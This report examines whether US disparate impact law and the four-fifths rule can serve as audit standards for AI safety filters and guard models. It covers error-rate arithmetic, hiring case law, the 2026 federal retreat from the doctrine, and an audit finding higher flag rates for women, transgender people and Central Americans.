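# Disparate impact tests as audit standards for AI safety filters

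## What safety filters get wrong and what disparate impact law asks

A safety filter is software that blocks text, images or video that it classifies as harmful. Companies use filters on chatbots, comment sections and image generators, but the filters miss some harmful material and block some that is harmless. Wrongful blocks affect some groups more than others. For example, a filter trained on abusive posts about Muslims or transgender people can treat the names of those groups as signs of abuse and block ordinary sentences that contain them.

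US discrimination law has dealt with a similar problem in hiring for half a century. An employer applies the same rule to everybody and intends no harm, but the rule shuts out one group far more than another. Lawyers call this disparate impact when the employer cannot justify the rule. Courts use a three-step test to separate justified gaps from unjustified ones, and an auditor could in principle apply the same steps to a safety filter. How well that would work depends on how filters go wrong and on what each step is for.

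### From a score to a block

A typical filter first turns a text into a number. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to a free filter that outside developers can add to their own products, lists thirteen categories of harm, including hate, harassment, self-harm and violence. For each category, the model returns a true-or-false flag and a score between 0 and 1 representing its confidence that the input belongs in that category. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which the model flags, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which it does not.

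The threshold is the cut-off that turns a score into a yes or a no. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals and "not as an automatic blocking decision", so whoever builds the product decides what to block. Sample code in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API*, a page for users of that company's guardrail software, adds a developer-set limit of 0.5 on the violence score, but the developer could choose another value. A lower threshold catches more harmful material but also stops more harmless material, and a higher one does the reverse, so two companies can run the same model and make quite different mistakes. The mistakes can also change when the threshold doesn't, because OpenAI keeps upgrading the model and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration.

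Many newer filters, including Meta's prominent Llama Guard family, are guard models, which are language models that label another model's prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. An administrator can change what Llama Guard blocks without retraining it by supplying a written policy along with the text, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a survey by Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026). Guard models also produce scores. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a test of filters in seven Southeast Asian languages, calculated scores from the probabilities that each model gave to the words "safe" and "unsafe".

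### Counting the errors

To count errors an auditor needs a reference label for every item, meaning a human judgement that the item is harmless or harmful. With labels in hand, four rates follow:

- The flag rate is the share of all items in a group that the filter blocks, rightly or wrongly.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks.
- The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through.
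- The pass rate is one minus the flag rate or, among harmless items only, one minus the false positive rate. Anyone who quotes a pass rate has to state which of these it is.

*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, notes that a high false positive rate makes a service less usable and a high false negative rate exposes people to unsafe content. The counts below are invented.

| | Texts that mention group A | Texts that mention group B |
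|---|---|---|
| All texts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless texts | 900 | 800 |
| Harmless texts that the filter blocks | 45 | 80 |
| Harmful texts | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful texts that the filter blocks | 80 | 160 |
| **Flag rate** | 125 of 1,000 = 12.5% | 240 of 1,000 = 24% |
| **False positive rate** | 45 of 900 = 5% | 80 of 800 = 10% |
| **False negative rate** | 20 of 100 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| **Pass rate, all texts** | 87.5% | 76% |
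| **Pass rate, harmless texts** | 95% | 90% |

The filter blocks nearly twice as many texts about group B, mostly because twice as many of those texts are harmful. If its false positive rate were 5 per cent for both groups, it would still block 200 of the texts about group B (40 harmless and 160 harmful), a flag rate of 20 per cent. Only the remaining four percentage points, or 40 texts, come from the filter's higher false positive rate for group B. An auditor who had flag rates but no reference labels could not tell these two causes apart.

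The labels themselves are open to dispute. Tasawong and colleagues had four annotators judge each pair of prompt and response in one part of their benchmark, and the annotators disagreed more about culturally specific material than about generic topics. Some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe, for example, while others considered it unsafe. When there was no clear majority, the researchers gave the item a third label, "sensitive". The filters they tested could output only "safe" or "harmful", so they counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. Blocking a contested remark therefore counts as a false positive if a user typed it, but as correct if a chatbot did. Other conventions would be just as defensible and would produce different error rates.

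### Writers, the people they write about, and readers

Suppose a filter blocks a doctor's accurate article about health care for transgender teenagers. The doctor loses readers, transgender people lose an ordinary, truthful discussion of their lives, and a teenager, parent or teacher looking for the information does not find it. The author, subject and reader may be the same person, as when a transgender woman writes about her own life for others like her, but they are often different people, and the evidence about them comes from different kinds of study.

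Research on language and dialect shows harm to writers. Kath and colleagues mention dialect markers as one of the false cues that researchers have tried to stop classifiers from using. Tasawong and colleagues tested how well twenty models sorted prompts on general safety topics. Scores were on average 5.7 points (out of 100) lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, and lowest in Tamil and Burmese. Their main measure combines missed harm and wrongful blocks across all possible thresholds, so the drop does not show how many harmless Tamil texts a filter in use would block.

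The evidence is more direct for the people written about. Toxicity classifiers commonly flag harmless statements that mention minority groups and miss abuse that avoids obvious words, as Kath and colleagues report from earlier work. OpenAI acknowledges in *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) that its model may be biased towards certain demographic attributes, and describes a partial remedy. Engineers wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap either with a group name, to make a hateful example, or with an object such as "black blanket", to make a safe one. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples considerably improved an earlier version's detection of hate. But in the template as OpenAI describes it, group names appear only in the hateful sentences, so it gives the model no examples of harmless sentences about those groups. The document reports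 accuracy for each category of harm but no error rates for any group, so an outsider cannot check how much the remedy reduced the bias.

Readers are the hardest to study, because a blocked text leaves little trace of who would have read it.

Like OpenAI's templates, most audits of filters measure identity mentions, meaning words or names in a text that refer to a group, whoever wrote the text. They do so because collections of posts rarely include information about who wrote them. A gap in error rates between texts that mention Muslims and texts that mention Christians is therefore good evidence about how a filter treats a subject. It is weaker evidence about how the filter treats Muslim users, because some of them never mention their religion and many of their critics mention it often. Discrimination law mostly protects people, so the difference between mentioning a group and belonging to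 it will recur in this report.

### Griggs and the three steps

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Before it took effect in July 1965, the Duke Power Company kept Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina in the Labor Department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four departments. The company then dropped that policy and made a high school diploma a condition of moving out of Labor. New recruits to the better departments also had to pass two aptitude tests, with a pass mark that would have screened out about half of all high school graduates. Thirteen of the plant's fourteen Black workers sued. The Court of Appeals upheld the diploma and test requirements because it found no discriminatory purpose, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the workers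 in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971).

The decision relied on figures from outside the plant. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, against 12 per cent of Black men. In another case, 58 per cent of white candidates and 6 per cent of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the two in use at Dan River. The company had never studied whether its requirements predicted good work. A vice president testified that they would generally improve the workforce, but white employees who had arrived before the diploma rule were doing their jobs well without one. The company also paid two thirds of the tuition for workers who wanted to finish school, but this did not help its case. Chief Justice Burger made "business necessity" the standard and wrote that good intent "does not redeem employment procedures" that hold minorities back and have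 nothing to do with ability on the job.

Later cases turned this reasoning into a sequence. In 1989 the Supreme Court lightened the employer's part of it, holding in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* that an employer need only produce evidence of a business justification and need not persuade the court. Congress objected. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 declared that *Wards Cove* had weakened civil rights protections, and it wrote the older understanding of business necessity into statute. Under Title VII as it has stood since, in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (2010), a claim runs as follows:

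1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a gap in outcomes between protected groups. The gap alone, before anyone has asked about reasons, goes by the name of adverse impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same need with a smaller gap, which the employer refuses to adopt.

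In the opening step, the plaintiff has to name the practice, and can challenge a decision process as a whole only if its parts are "not capable of separation for analysis". A filter has several parts that might cause a gap (the model, the threshold, the written policy, a list of banned words), and they may belong to different companies. In a briefing defending the doctrine for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an advocacy coalition, civil rights lawyer Chiraag Bains explains that courts compare the people an employer selected with those who were qualified and available, not with the population at large. Courts usually also look for a gap too large to be explained by chance. For a filter, the closest equivalent to a qualified applicant is a harmless text. By that analogy, the false positive rate fits the legal comparison better than the flag rate because it excludes harmful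 texts.

### Disparate treatment

Disparate treatment, the older and more familiar counterpart of disparate impact, means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. The Supreme Court compared the two in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about a promotion exam. Business necessity is not a defence to disparate treatment. An operator who put the word "transgender" on a list of banned terms would come close to disparate treatment, at least of a topic. If a model had learned to score texts containing the word higher without anyone instructing it to, the complaint would be one of disparate impact.

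The two prohibitions can conflict. An engineer could shrink the gap in the table above by setting a higher threshold for texts about group B. Title VII forbids the equivalent fix in hiring, which is to use different cut-off scores for applicants of different races, religions or sexes. It is unclear whether a threshold that depends on a word in a text would count as the same practice.

*Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines fifteen legal actions over algorithms and observes that the technical literature tends to equate disparate treatment with the use of a protected variable and disparate impact with unequal outcomes. This definition of disparate impact includes only the first step of the legal test and omits the other two, in which the defendant can justify the gap and the plaintiff can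 propose a better alternative.

### Two questions

Disparate impact law may not bind the makers of filters. Title VII governs employment, and blocking a user's paragraph about Ramadan is not an employment decision. Bains lists nine other federal statutes that cover unjustified effects in fields such as housing, credit, voting and federally funded programmes, but acknowledges that they leave gaps. The federal government has meanwhile turned against the doctrine. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, the Justice Department issued an opinion in June 2026 declaring the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's way of enforcing it unlawful, but the opinion is not legally binding and workers can still bring claims.

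A company can voluntarily adopt disparate impact tests as an audit standard, so whether they measure the right thing matters even where no statute applies. The answer depends on arithmetic rather than on what courts decide about coverage. In *Griggs* the favourable outcome was scarce, with rates of 34 and 12 per cent for the two groups, whereas a tolerable filter lets nearly all harmless text through. The filter in the table wrongly blocks 10 per cent of harmless texts about group B and 5 per cent of those about group A. Its impact ratio (one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the best-treated group) is 90 over 95, or about 0.95. The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb from 1978, finds evidence of adverse impact only when the ratio is below 0.8, so it would not flag this filter despite the doubled error rate for group B.

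## The four-fifths rule in hiring law, from 1978 to the 2026 Justice Department opinion

Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule to decide which hiring gaps to examine further. The rule is used in the first step of a disparate impact claim. Courts never accepted 0.8 as the legal line between fair and unfair, though many software developers have treated it that way. By late 2026, the agencies that adopted the rule were abandoning it.

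### A compromise between 70 and 90 per cent

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the 80 per cent threshold to guidance that California issued in 1972, but they found no official explanation of why the drafters chose that figure. According to an anecdotal account of the drafting, some of the people involved wanted to begin with a statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff had no practical way to run one. The drafters also disagreed about how large a gap should count, with one camp at 70 per cent and another at 90, and they compromised on 80. Staff could work out the ratio by hand, and if an employer was above the threshold, they had no reason to go on to a statistical test.

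A 1974 memo made the four-fifths ratio a trigger for further scrutiny by the Office of Federal Contract Compliance, which dealt with government contractors. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Justice and Labor wrote it into their joint Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC then had up to 80,000 investigations a year, and its chair, Eleanor Holmes Norton, wanted to prioritize the cases with the most money at stake for workers. In later questions and answers on the Guidelines, the agencies explained that the ratio was "not intended as a legal definition" but as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies.

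### The text and its exceptions

To apply section 4(D) of the Guidelines (29 CFR 1607.4(D)), an investigator calculates the selection rate for each race, sex or ethnic group, which is the share of the group's applicants whom the employer selects. The investigator then divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio. A ratio below four-fifths will "generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact", and a higher one generally will not. This sentence concerns agencies, not courts, and the word "generally" lets the agencies depart from the four-fifths threshold.

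Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give the example of an employer that selects 90 per cent of white applicants and 67 per cent of Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.74, which counts as evidence of adverse impact because it is below 0.8. The employer would have had to select 72 per cent of Black applicants to reach that threshold.

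Under the Guidelines, an employer with a ratio of 0.74 has to validate its selection procedure, usually with a study showing that the procedure tests for or predicts good work. The ratio does not by itself make the employer liable. Employers with no adverse impact don't have to do such a study. Because validation is technical and expensive, employers have had a strong incentive to stay above 0.8, whatever the quality of their tests.

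The rule has exceptions because a fixed ratio can be wrong in both directions. A ratio above 0.8 can still be evidence of adverse impact if the gap in selection rates is both statistically significant (too large to attribute to chance) and practically significant. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if it is based on small numbers. Recruiting can also skew the ratio. An employer that recruits heavily among a minority may attract more applicants and then reject a larger share of them, which lowers the group's selection rate. An employer that discourages minority applicants can have a misleadingly high ratio.

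Raghavan and Kim illustrate the problem of small numbers with two firms that each hire 30 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.67. The first firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The second hires three of ten men and two of ten women. If the second firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. Even at the first firm, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten, by a standard z-test.

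The rule is also harder on selective employers than on lenient ones, as more of Raghavan and Kim's examples show:

| Example | Higher selection rate | Lower selection rate | Gap in percentage points | Impact ratio | Below 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 90% | 67% | 23 | 0.74 | Yes |
| Two firms of different sizes | 30% | 20% | 10 | 0.67 | Yes |
| Very selective employer | 2% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes |
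| Lenient employer | 90% | 73% | 17 | 0.81 | No |

The very selective employer fails the rule with a gap of half a percentage point, while the lenient one passes with a gap of 17 points. Raghavan and Kim doubt that the selective employer, whose process affects far fewer Black applicants, is the more serious threat to equal opportunity. Safety filters are at the lenient end, where the rule is least sensitive to gaps.

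### The rule in court

Judges have treated the ratio as one piece of evidence among several. In 1985 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the rule as not legally binding. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), a plurality of the Supreme Court observed that the rule had attracted technical criticism and had "not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". In 2010 the Third Circuit found that it had "not been particularly persuasive" as a precondition for bringing a claim.

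*Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) is the closest parallel to a safety filter among these cases. Black police officers challenged a drug test that used hair samples. Nearly all officers of both races passed, so the ratio of their pass rates was far above 0.8, but the First Circuit found evidence of adverse impact. The judges accepted that the rule "may serve as a helpful benchmark in certain circumstances" but warned courts not to treat it as generally decisive.

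Some courts have accepted a ratio below 0.8 as enough for the first step of a disparate impact claim, and others have not, particularly where samples were small. Raghavan and Kim conclude that under current law a low ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient. Watkins and Chen go further and call the ratio irrelevant to a legal finding of disparate impact, which is too strong given the cases where it did suffice.

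Courts put more weight on significance tests than on the four-fifths rule, and some also ask whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice. The parties must first agree on whom to compare. Watkins and Chen ask whether the reference population for firefighters who serve Brooklyn should be the borough or all of New York City. Plaintiffs have lost cases because they chose too broad a population.

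The ratio has had little legal use outside employment. Watkins and Chen found no mention of it in the federal fair lending regulations, and the Justice Department cautioned in its manual on federally funded programmes that the ratio does not suit every type of disparity.

### How a rule of thumb became a metric

In *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015), the computer scientist Feldman and colleagues defined a data set as having disparate impact whenever the ratio of two groups' rates of favourable outcomes was 0.8 or less. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) compared this definition with the federal Guidelines in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, an earlier version of the 2024 paper, and found four changes. A low ratio, which the Guidelines treated as evidence of disparate impact, became disparate impact by definition. The new definition also covered any decision with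 a good and a bad outcome, not only hiring, and any division of people into two groups, not only those based on race, sex or ethnicity. Finally, it used the majority group as the standard of comparison instead of the group with the highest rate, which gives the wrong result whenever a minority has the highest rate.

The same paper points out that the ratio depends on which outcome one counts. The lenient employer in the table selects 90 per cent of one group and 73 per cent of the other, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But it rejects 10 per cent of the first group and 27 per cent of the second, so members of the second group are 2.7 times as likely to be rejected. Filters have no equivalent of the custom in hiring that determines which outcome to count, so an auditor could as easily compare block rates as pass rates.

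Fairness toolkits spread the metric further. By February 2022, developers had downloaded the toolkits in Watkins and colleagues' survey at least 600,000 times, and most of these toolkits suggested a threshold of 0.8. The documentation of Audit-AI, from the hiring-technology company pymetrics, described this threshold as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but the researchers found a data scientist who noticed this, looked up the figure in IBM's toolkit and used it.

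Aequitas, another of the toolkits, extended the threshold to other measures, including false positive rates. In its example report, a group passed if its rate was between 0.8 and 1.25 times the reference group's. Both this check and the hiring rule are called the 80 per cent rule, but the hypothetical filter in the previous section passes the hiring rule and fails the Aequitas check, because its false positive rate for group B is twice that for group A.

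Raghavan and Kim are more worried about what happens when developers build a model around the ratio. A court reviews decisions an employer has already made, but a developer can instruct a learning algorithm to find the most accurate model whose ratio stays above 0.8. Hiring-software firms often run the tests, delete the data that contribute to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. The firms present this as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination, but it also makes it hard for a plaintiff to get past the first step of a claim. A model can also pass without being any good, since one that picks applicants at random would satisfy the rule.

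### The federal retreat

The federal government objects to liability for unequal outcomes as such, not to the arithmetic of the four-fifths rule. In April 2025 President Trump rejected disparate impact liability in Executive Order 14281, on the ground that it creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination, as the Justice Department quotes the order. That December the department removed disparate impact from its rules for federally funded programmes.

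The fullest legal argument came on 9 June 2026 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), written by the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, in response to a question from the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. The Office argues that the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection promises equal treatment, not equal results. Because nearly every job requirement has a worse effect on some protected group than on another, it reasons, an employer who fears a lawsuit over such a gap has a reason to make decisions by race. The government may not push employers into discrimination that it could not practise itself, according to the Office.

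The Office did not conclude that Title VII's disparate impact provisions are void. Instead it read them narrowly, as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination that a plaintiff cannot prove directly. The phrase comes from Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The Office also relied on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to impose liability only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. To bring employment law into line, it proposed three corrections:

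1. An employer can establish business necessity by showing that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are presumptively related to the job.
2. From the first complaint onwards, the plaintiff must show that the particular practice caused the gap, and not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
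3. The plaintiff must prove that an alternative would both narrow the gap and serve the employer equally well, taking cost into account. If the cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, that is not enough.

The first correction would change the most. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court struck down a diploma requirement and aptitude tests. The Office replies that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. But it concedes that the Court ruled against the company despite findings that it had no such intent. A safety filter would meet the new standard very easily, because a filter that catches any appreciable amount of abuse is at least "helpful".

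The Office does not discuss the four-fifths rule itself. It objects to what happens under the Guidelines after an employer falls short, particularly the paperwork of validation. It counts 34 essential items of documentation for a study showing that test scores predict job performance, 19 for one showing that a test samples the actual work, and 25 for one showing that a test measures a trait important to the job. In a footnote that bears more directly on the rule, the Office complains that employers often cannot know whether a practice has an adverse impact until they compare groups, so the Guidelines bring race into the evaluation of nearly every practice. Yet it also accepts statistical gaps as evidence of intentional discrimination, and producing that evidence requires comparing groups.

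Agencies acted quickly. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on voluntary affirmative action on 30 June. On 31 July the Office of Personnel Management, which took over much of the Civil Service Commission's work, removed references to the Guidelines from the federal government's own hiring rules but kept the requirement that hiring practices be related to the job. In August the Labor Department rescinded its race and sex discrimination rules for federal contractors. According to HR Daily Advisor, these included its contractor-compliance office's only regulations containing the Guidelines. The Education Department also moved away from disparate impact in July, as did the Federal Trade Commission in August. The EEOC later voted to rescind its guidance on arrest and conviction records, after the Office of Legal Counsel had criticised it for discouraging background checks.

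According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC planned to rescind the four-fifths rule and the other interpretive parts of its own copy of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. It did not open the rescission to public comment. A separate proposal to end the duty to keep selection records by race, sex and ethnicity must go through comment. By October the rescission had reached the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported. In early December there was still no report of a final rule.

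### The reply from the doctrine's defenders

Pauline Kim, who had criticised the four-fifths rule with Raghavan, also defends disparate impact law. She and Olatunde Johnson, a law professor at Columbia, answered the Office of Legal Counsel in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the Office misdescribed the doctrine, and that Title VII does not require racial proportionality because an employer with a large gap can keep a practice that it can justify. They also say the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions that applied and upheld it.

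Former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, had made a similar case on 1 July. The law firm Husch Blackwell summarizes their objections in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The officials noted that no other justice joined the Scalia opinion on which the Office relies heavily, and that *Callais* concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts, which is very different from a hiring test. They also called disparate impact one of the few legal safeguards that make employers check automated decision systems for unjustified barriers.

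Much of the Office's argument depends on whether fear of lawsuits leads employers to decide by race, a claim it supports with court opinions and legal scholarship rather than data on employers' behaviour. Its main example is *Ricci*, in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters had outperformed the others. The Supreme Court ruled against the city, holding that an employer needs a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable before it takes such a step. The law therefore already forbids the overreaction that worries the Office. The Office answers that the city overreacted anyway, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

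The text of the statute also poses a difficulty for the Office's reading of business necessity. Title VII requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is related to the job. The Office presumes that most common requirements are job-related, which shifts much of that burden back to the worker. The Office has a stronger case on causation, because the 1991 amendments kept the plaintiff's duty to show that a particular practice caused the gap.

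### What survives

The federal retreat has not changed Title VII. Workers can still sue, and state agencies can enforce their own laws, some of which are stricter. Some states and cities, including New York City, now require bias audits of automated hiring tools.

Withdrawing the Guidelines may even hurt employers. According to the National Law Review, the 1978 text gave them an officially approved way to prove business necessity. Without it, they would face the same lawsuits with less certainty about what counts as a good defence. Courts may still find the old validation principles persuasive, since these draw on decades of testing science and Supreme Court precedent.

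The four-fifths rule itself had less legal force to lose, because the definition of adverse impact was always guidance. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* acknowledges that under Title VII the agency can make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting.

### Borrowing the rule for a filter

A company can audit its own filter by any standard it likes, so it can still use the four-fifths rule despite the federal retreat. But it should not advertise a ratio above 0.8 as compliance with discrimination law, because such a ratio does not establish compliance even for a hiring test.

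The ratio was one part of a procedure. A low ratio led an agency to question the employer, who could respond with evidence that its test was sound. An auditor who borrows only the ratio has no agreed way to respond when it is low. Auditors should also adopt the rule's exceptions, especially the one for small but significant gaps, because without it a filter with a high pass rate could hardly ever fail.

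The 80 per cent figure is the part of the rule that is hardest to justify borrowing for filter audits. California's drafters chose it for hiring, partly because their staff could not run statistical tests. A filter auditor can run such tests on a million posts in seconds. But with that much data, almost any gap will be statistically significant, as Raghavan and Kim warn, so the auditor still has to decide how large a gap matters. Neither the Guidelines nor the court cases provide a figure for filters.

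One reason to compare selection rates in hiring is that an employer never finds out how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so nobody can count how many it rejected wrongly. That reason largely disappears with filters, because people can still read a blocked post and label it harmful or harmless. Where such labels are available, Raghavan and Kim want audits to report how accurate a model is for each group. They would also check calibration, which for a filter means that posts with the same score are equally likely to be harmful whichever group they mention.

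Error rates also currently have a legal advantage. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer's purpose is to alter the racial balance. An operator who equalises flag rates across groups is pursuing a kind of balance, whereas reducing wrongful blocks of harmless posts corrects mistakes, which an operator would have reason to do even without discrimination law.

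Raw flag rates are still worth reporting, because biased labels cannot distort them. Suppose the people who label posts regard ordinary talk about gay relationships as obscene, and the filter has learned to flag it. The filter's false positive rate for such posts will look low because the labels count those flags as correct, so its high flag rate may be the only sign that something is wrong.

A company can game any of these measures by adding easy examples to its test set until the groups look alike, or by picking the one threshold at which their pass rates match. Raghavan and Kim would therefore make firms disclose how they chose the data, the threshold and the metric. They would also deny legal immunity to firms that pass, since the prospect of immunity would give a company a strong incentive to look for the test set on which its model performs best.

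## Three guard models and mentions of women, transgender people and Central Americans

In a June 2026 audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues ran seven filters over sentences from the web. They compared how often each filter flagged mentions of women and men, of transgender and cisgender (not transgender) people, and of people from different parts of the world. When the four-fifths rule is applied to their results for women and men, the guard model with the largest relative gap gets the best score.

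### The filters and the sentences

Three of the seven filters are guard models of similar size. Meta makes Llama Guard 3, Alibaba makes Qwen3Guard, and MD-Judge comes from the SALAD-Bench safety benchmark project. The other four are simpler tools that developers use to remove unwanted text from a language model's training data. Hatebase is a list of slurs, and Shutterstock is a list of sexual words. Dolma and HateBERT are classifiers for toxic and abusive language.

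The researchers took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used software to find people's names, looked up each person's gender and country of birth in the Wikidata database, and searched for words for nationalities and gender identities. This gave them 70,925 sentences for comparing genders, 47,031 for comparing transgender with cisgender mentions, and 9,975 for comparing regions.

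The researchers compared groups within a set of 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four simpler filters had flagged, so these sentences are far from typical of the web. The guard models' flag rates in these comparisons are mostly between 20 and 70 per cent, much higher than a chatbot's users would normally encounter. On another 257,210 sentences from the same documents, which none of the four filters had flagged, the guard models each flagged between 3,921 and 10,800, or roughly 1.5 to 4.2 per cent.

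The description of the set doesn't quite fit the results. If each sentence was flagged by at least one of the four filters, the four flag rates must add up to at least 100 per cent. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3 per cent, so the published rates must cover some sentences that none of the four flagged.

Each guard received its sentences as if a user had typed them into a chatbot. Guard models are built for chatbot traffic, so a line taken from a web page may cause errors that a real prompt would not.

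### Two readers and 500 sentences

A flag is a mistake only if the sentence is harmless, so the researchers asked two linguistics undergraduates, a man and a woman who were interns with the team, to judge 500 sentences. The pair would have kept 91.3 per cent of what the guard models flagged and 88.5 per cent of what the simpler filters flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes the hostile reception of a Black woman who sang about sex in the early 1970s. Another praises a lesbian and a Black drag queen as the most compelling characters in a story.

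The 91.3 per cent is the share of flagged sentences that the readers considered worth keeping. It is not a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless sentences that a filter flags. A filter that flagged one harmless sentence in a million and nothing else would score 100 per cent on the first measure and almost zero on the second. The researchers also deliberately included extra sentences on which the filters and guards disagreed. These are probably harder to judge than most, so the figure may not hold for everything the guards flagged.

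Unlike a guard model, the readers were also deciding whether to remove a document from training data, weighing the harm of keeping it against the harm of losing it. All three guards flagged an advertisement for call girls in Hyderabad, but the audit lists it among the sentences to keep because one reader thought sex workers might feel unrepresented without it. A company that runs a homework chatbot could reasonably block the same sentence. The readers were not always consistent, since they chose to remove a similar advertisement for webcam performers.

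The two readers agreed on 85 per cent of their verdicts. Because both chose to keep most sentences, they would have agreed about 72 per cent of the time by chance, so their score on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts chance agreement, was only 0.46 out of 1. Stranisci and colleagues describe the exercise as a first pass and accept that two people cannot represent the range of opinion about harm. The audit gives the readers' verdicts for each filter but not for each group, so readers of the audit cannot calculate a false positive rate for mentions of women or transgender people. The comparisons below therefore use flag rates.

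### More flags for women and transgender people

All three guard models flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men, and mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. The gaps are too large to be explained by chance.

| Flag rate | Men | Women | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 19.4% | 30.1% | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 31.3% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 48.1% |
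| Qwen3Guard | 42.1% | 56.5% | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for material whose safety depends on context, and the researchers counted it as unsafe. An operator who let controversial sentences through would get a lower flag rate. The audit's results for non-binary people are harder to use because its text and tables disagree. According to the text, all three guards had higher flag rates for non-binary people than for men, but in the table two of the three rates are lower.

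Sexual vocabulary may explain much of the pattern. In the set, 76.8 per cent of transgender mentions and 48.5 per cent of cisgender ones contained a word on the Shutterstock list. A guard that flagged a fixed share of the sentences containing a listed word, regardless of the group mentioned, and no other sentences would flag transgender mentions 1.58 times as often as cisgender ones (76.8 divided by 48.5). The actual multiples were 1.77 for Llama Guard, 1.46 for MD-Judge and 1.57 for Qwen3Guard. For women, the same calculation gives 1.30, and the actual multiples were 1.55, 1.38 and 1.34, in the same order.

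A reaction to sexual words could account for the whole transgender gap in MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, and for more than half of each of the other gaps. These are upper limits, because real guards also flag sentences without such words. This explanation leaves the most unexplained in Llama Guard, whose flags also overlap least with the word list (kappa of 0.25, against about 0.5 for the other two guards).

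A gap caused by vocabulary can still be unfair. Earlier research cited in the audit found that lists of this kind remove non-pornographic writing by gay and transgender people, sex educators and sex workers. But flag rates don't show how many of the flagged sentences were pornographic and how many were ordinary discussion, which an auditor would want to know.

### The Central American figures

In the audit, Llama Guard flagged 95.9 per cent of sentences that mention Central America or its people, compared with 26.2 per cent for other regions. Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7 per cent of the Central America sentences, and MD-Judge flagged 65.9 per cent. Stranisci and colleagues regard these results as evidence that guard models erase marginalised groups.

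Their other results suggest a different explanation. Shutterstock's list of sexual words flagged 99.3 per cent of the Central American sentences, while Hatebase's list of slurs flagged 0.2 per cent and HateBERT 0.4 per cent. In an earlier study of training data, *What Are They Filtering Out?*, two of the same researchers (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) found that the words the Shutterstock list matched most often included "sex", "porn" and "nude". They also found that pornographic actor was the most common occupation among Western women named in sentences flagged by word lists or classifiers, although it was not among the five most common for Western women in the whole sample.

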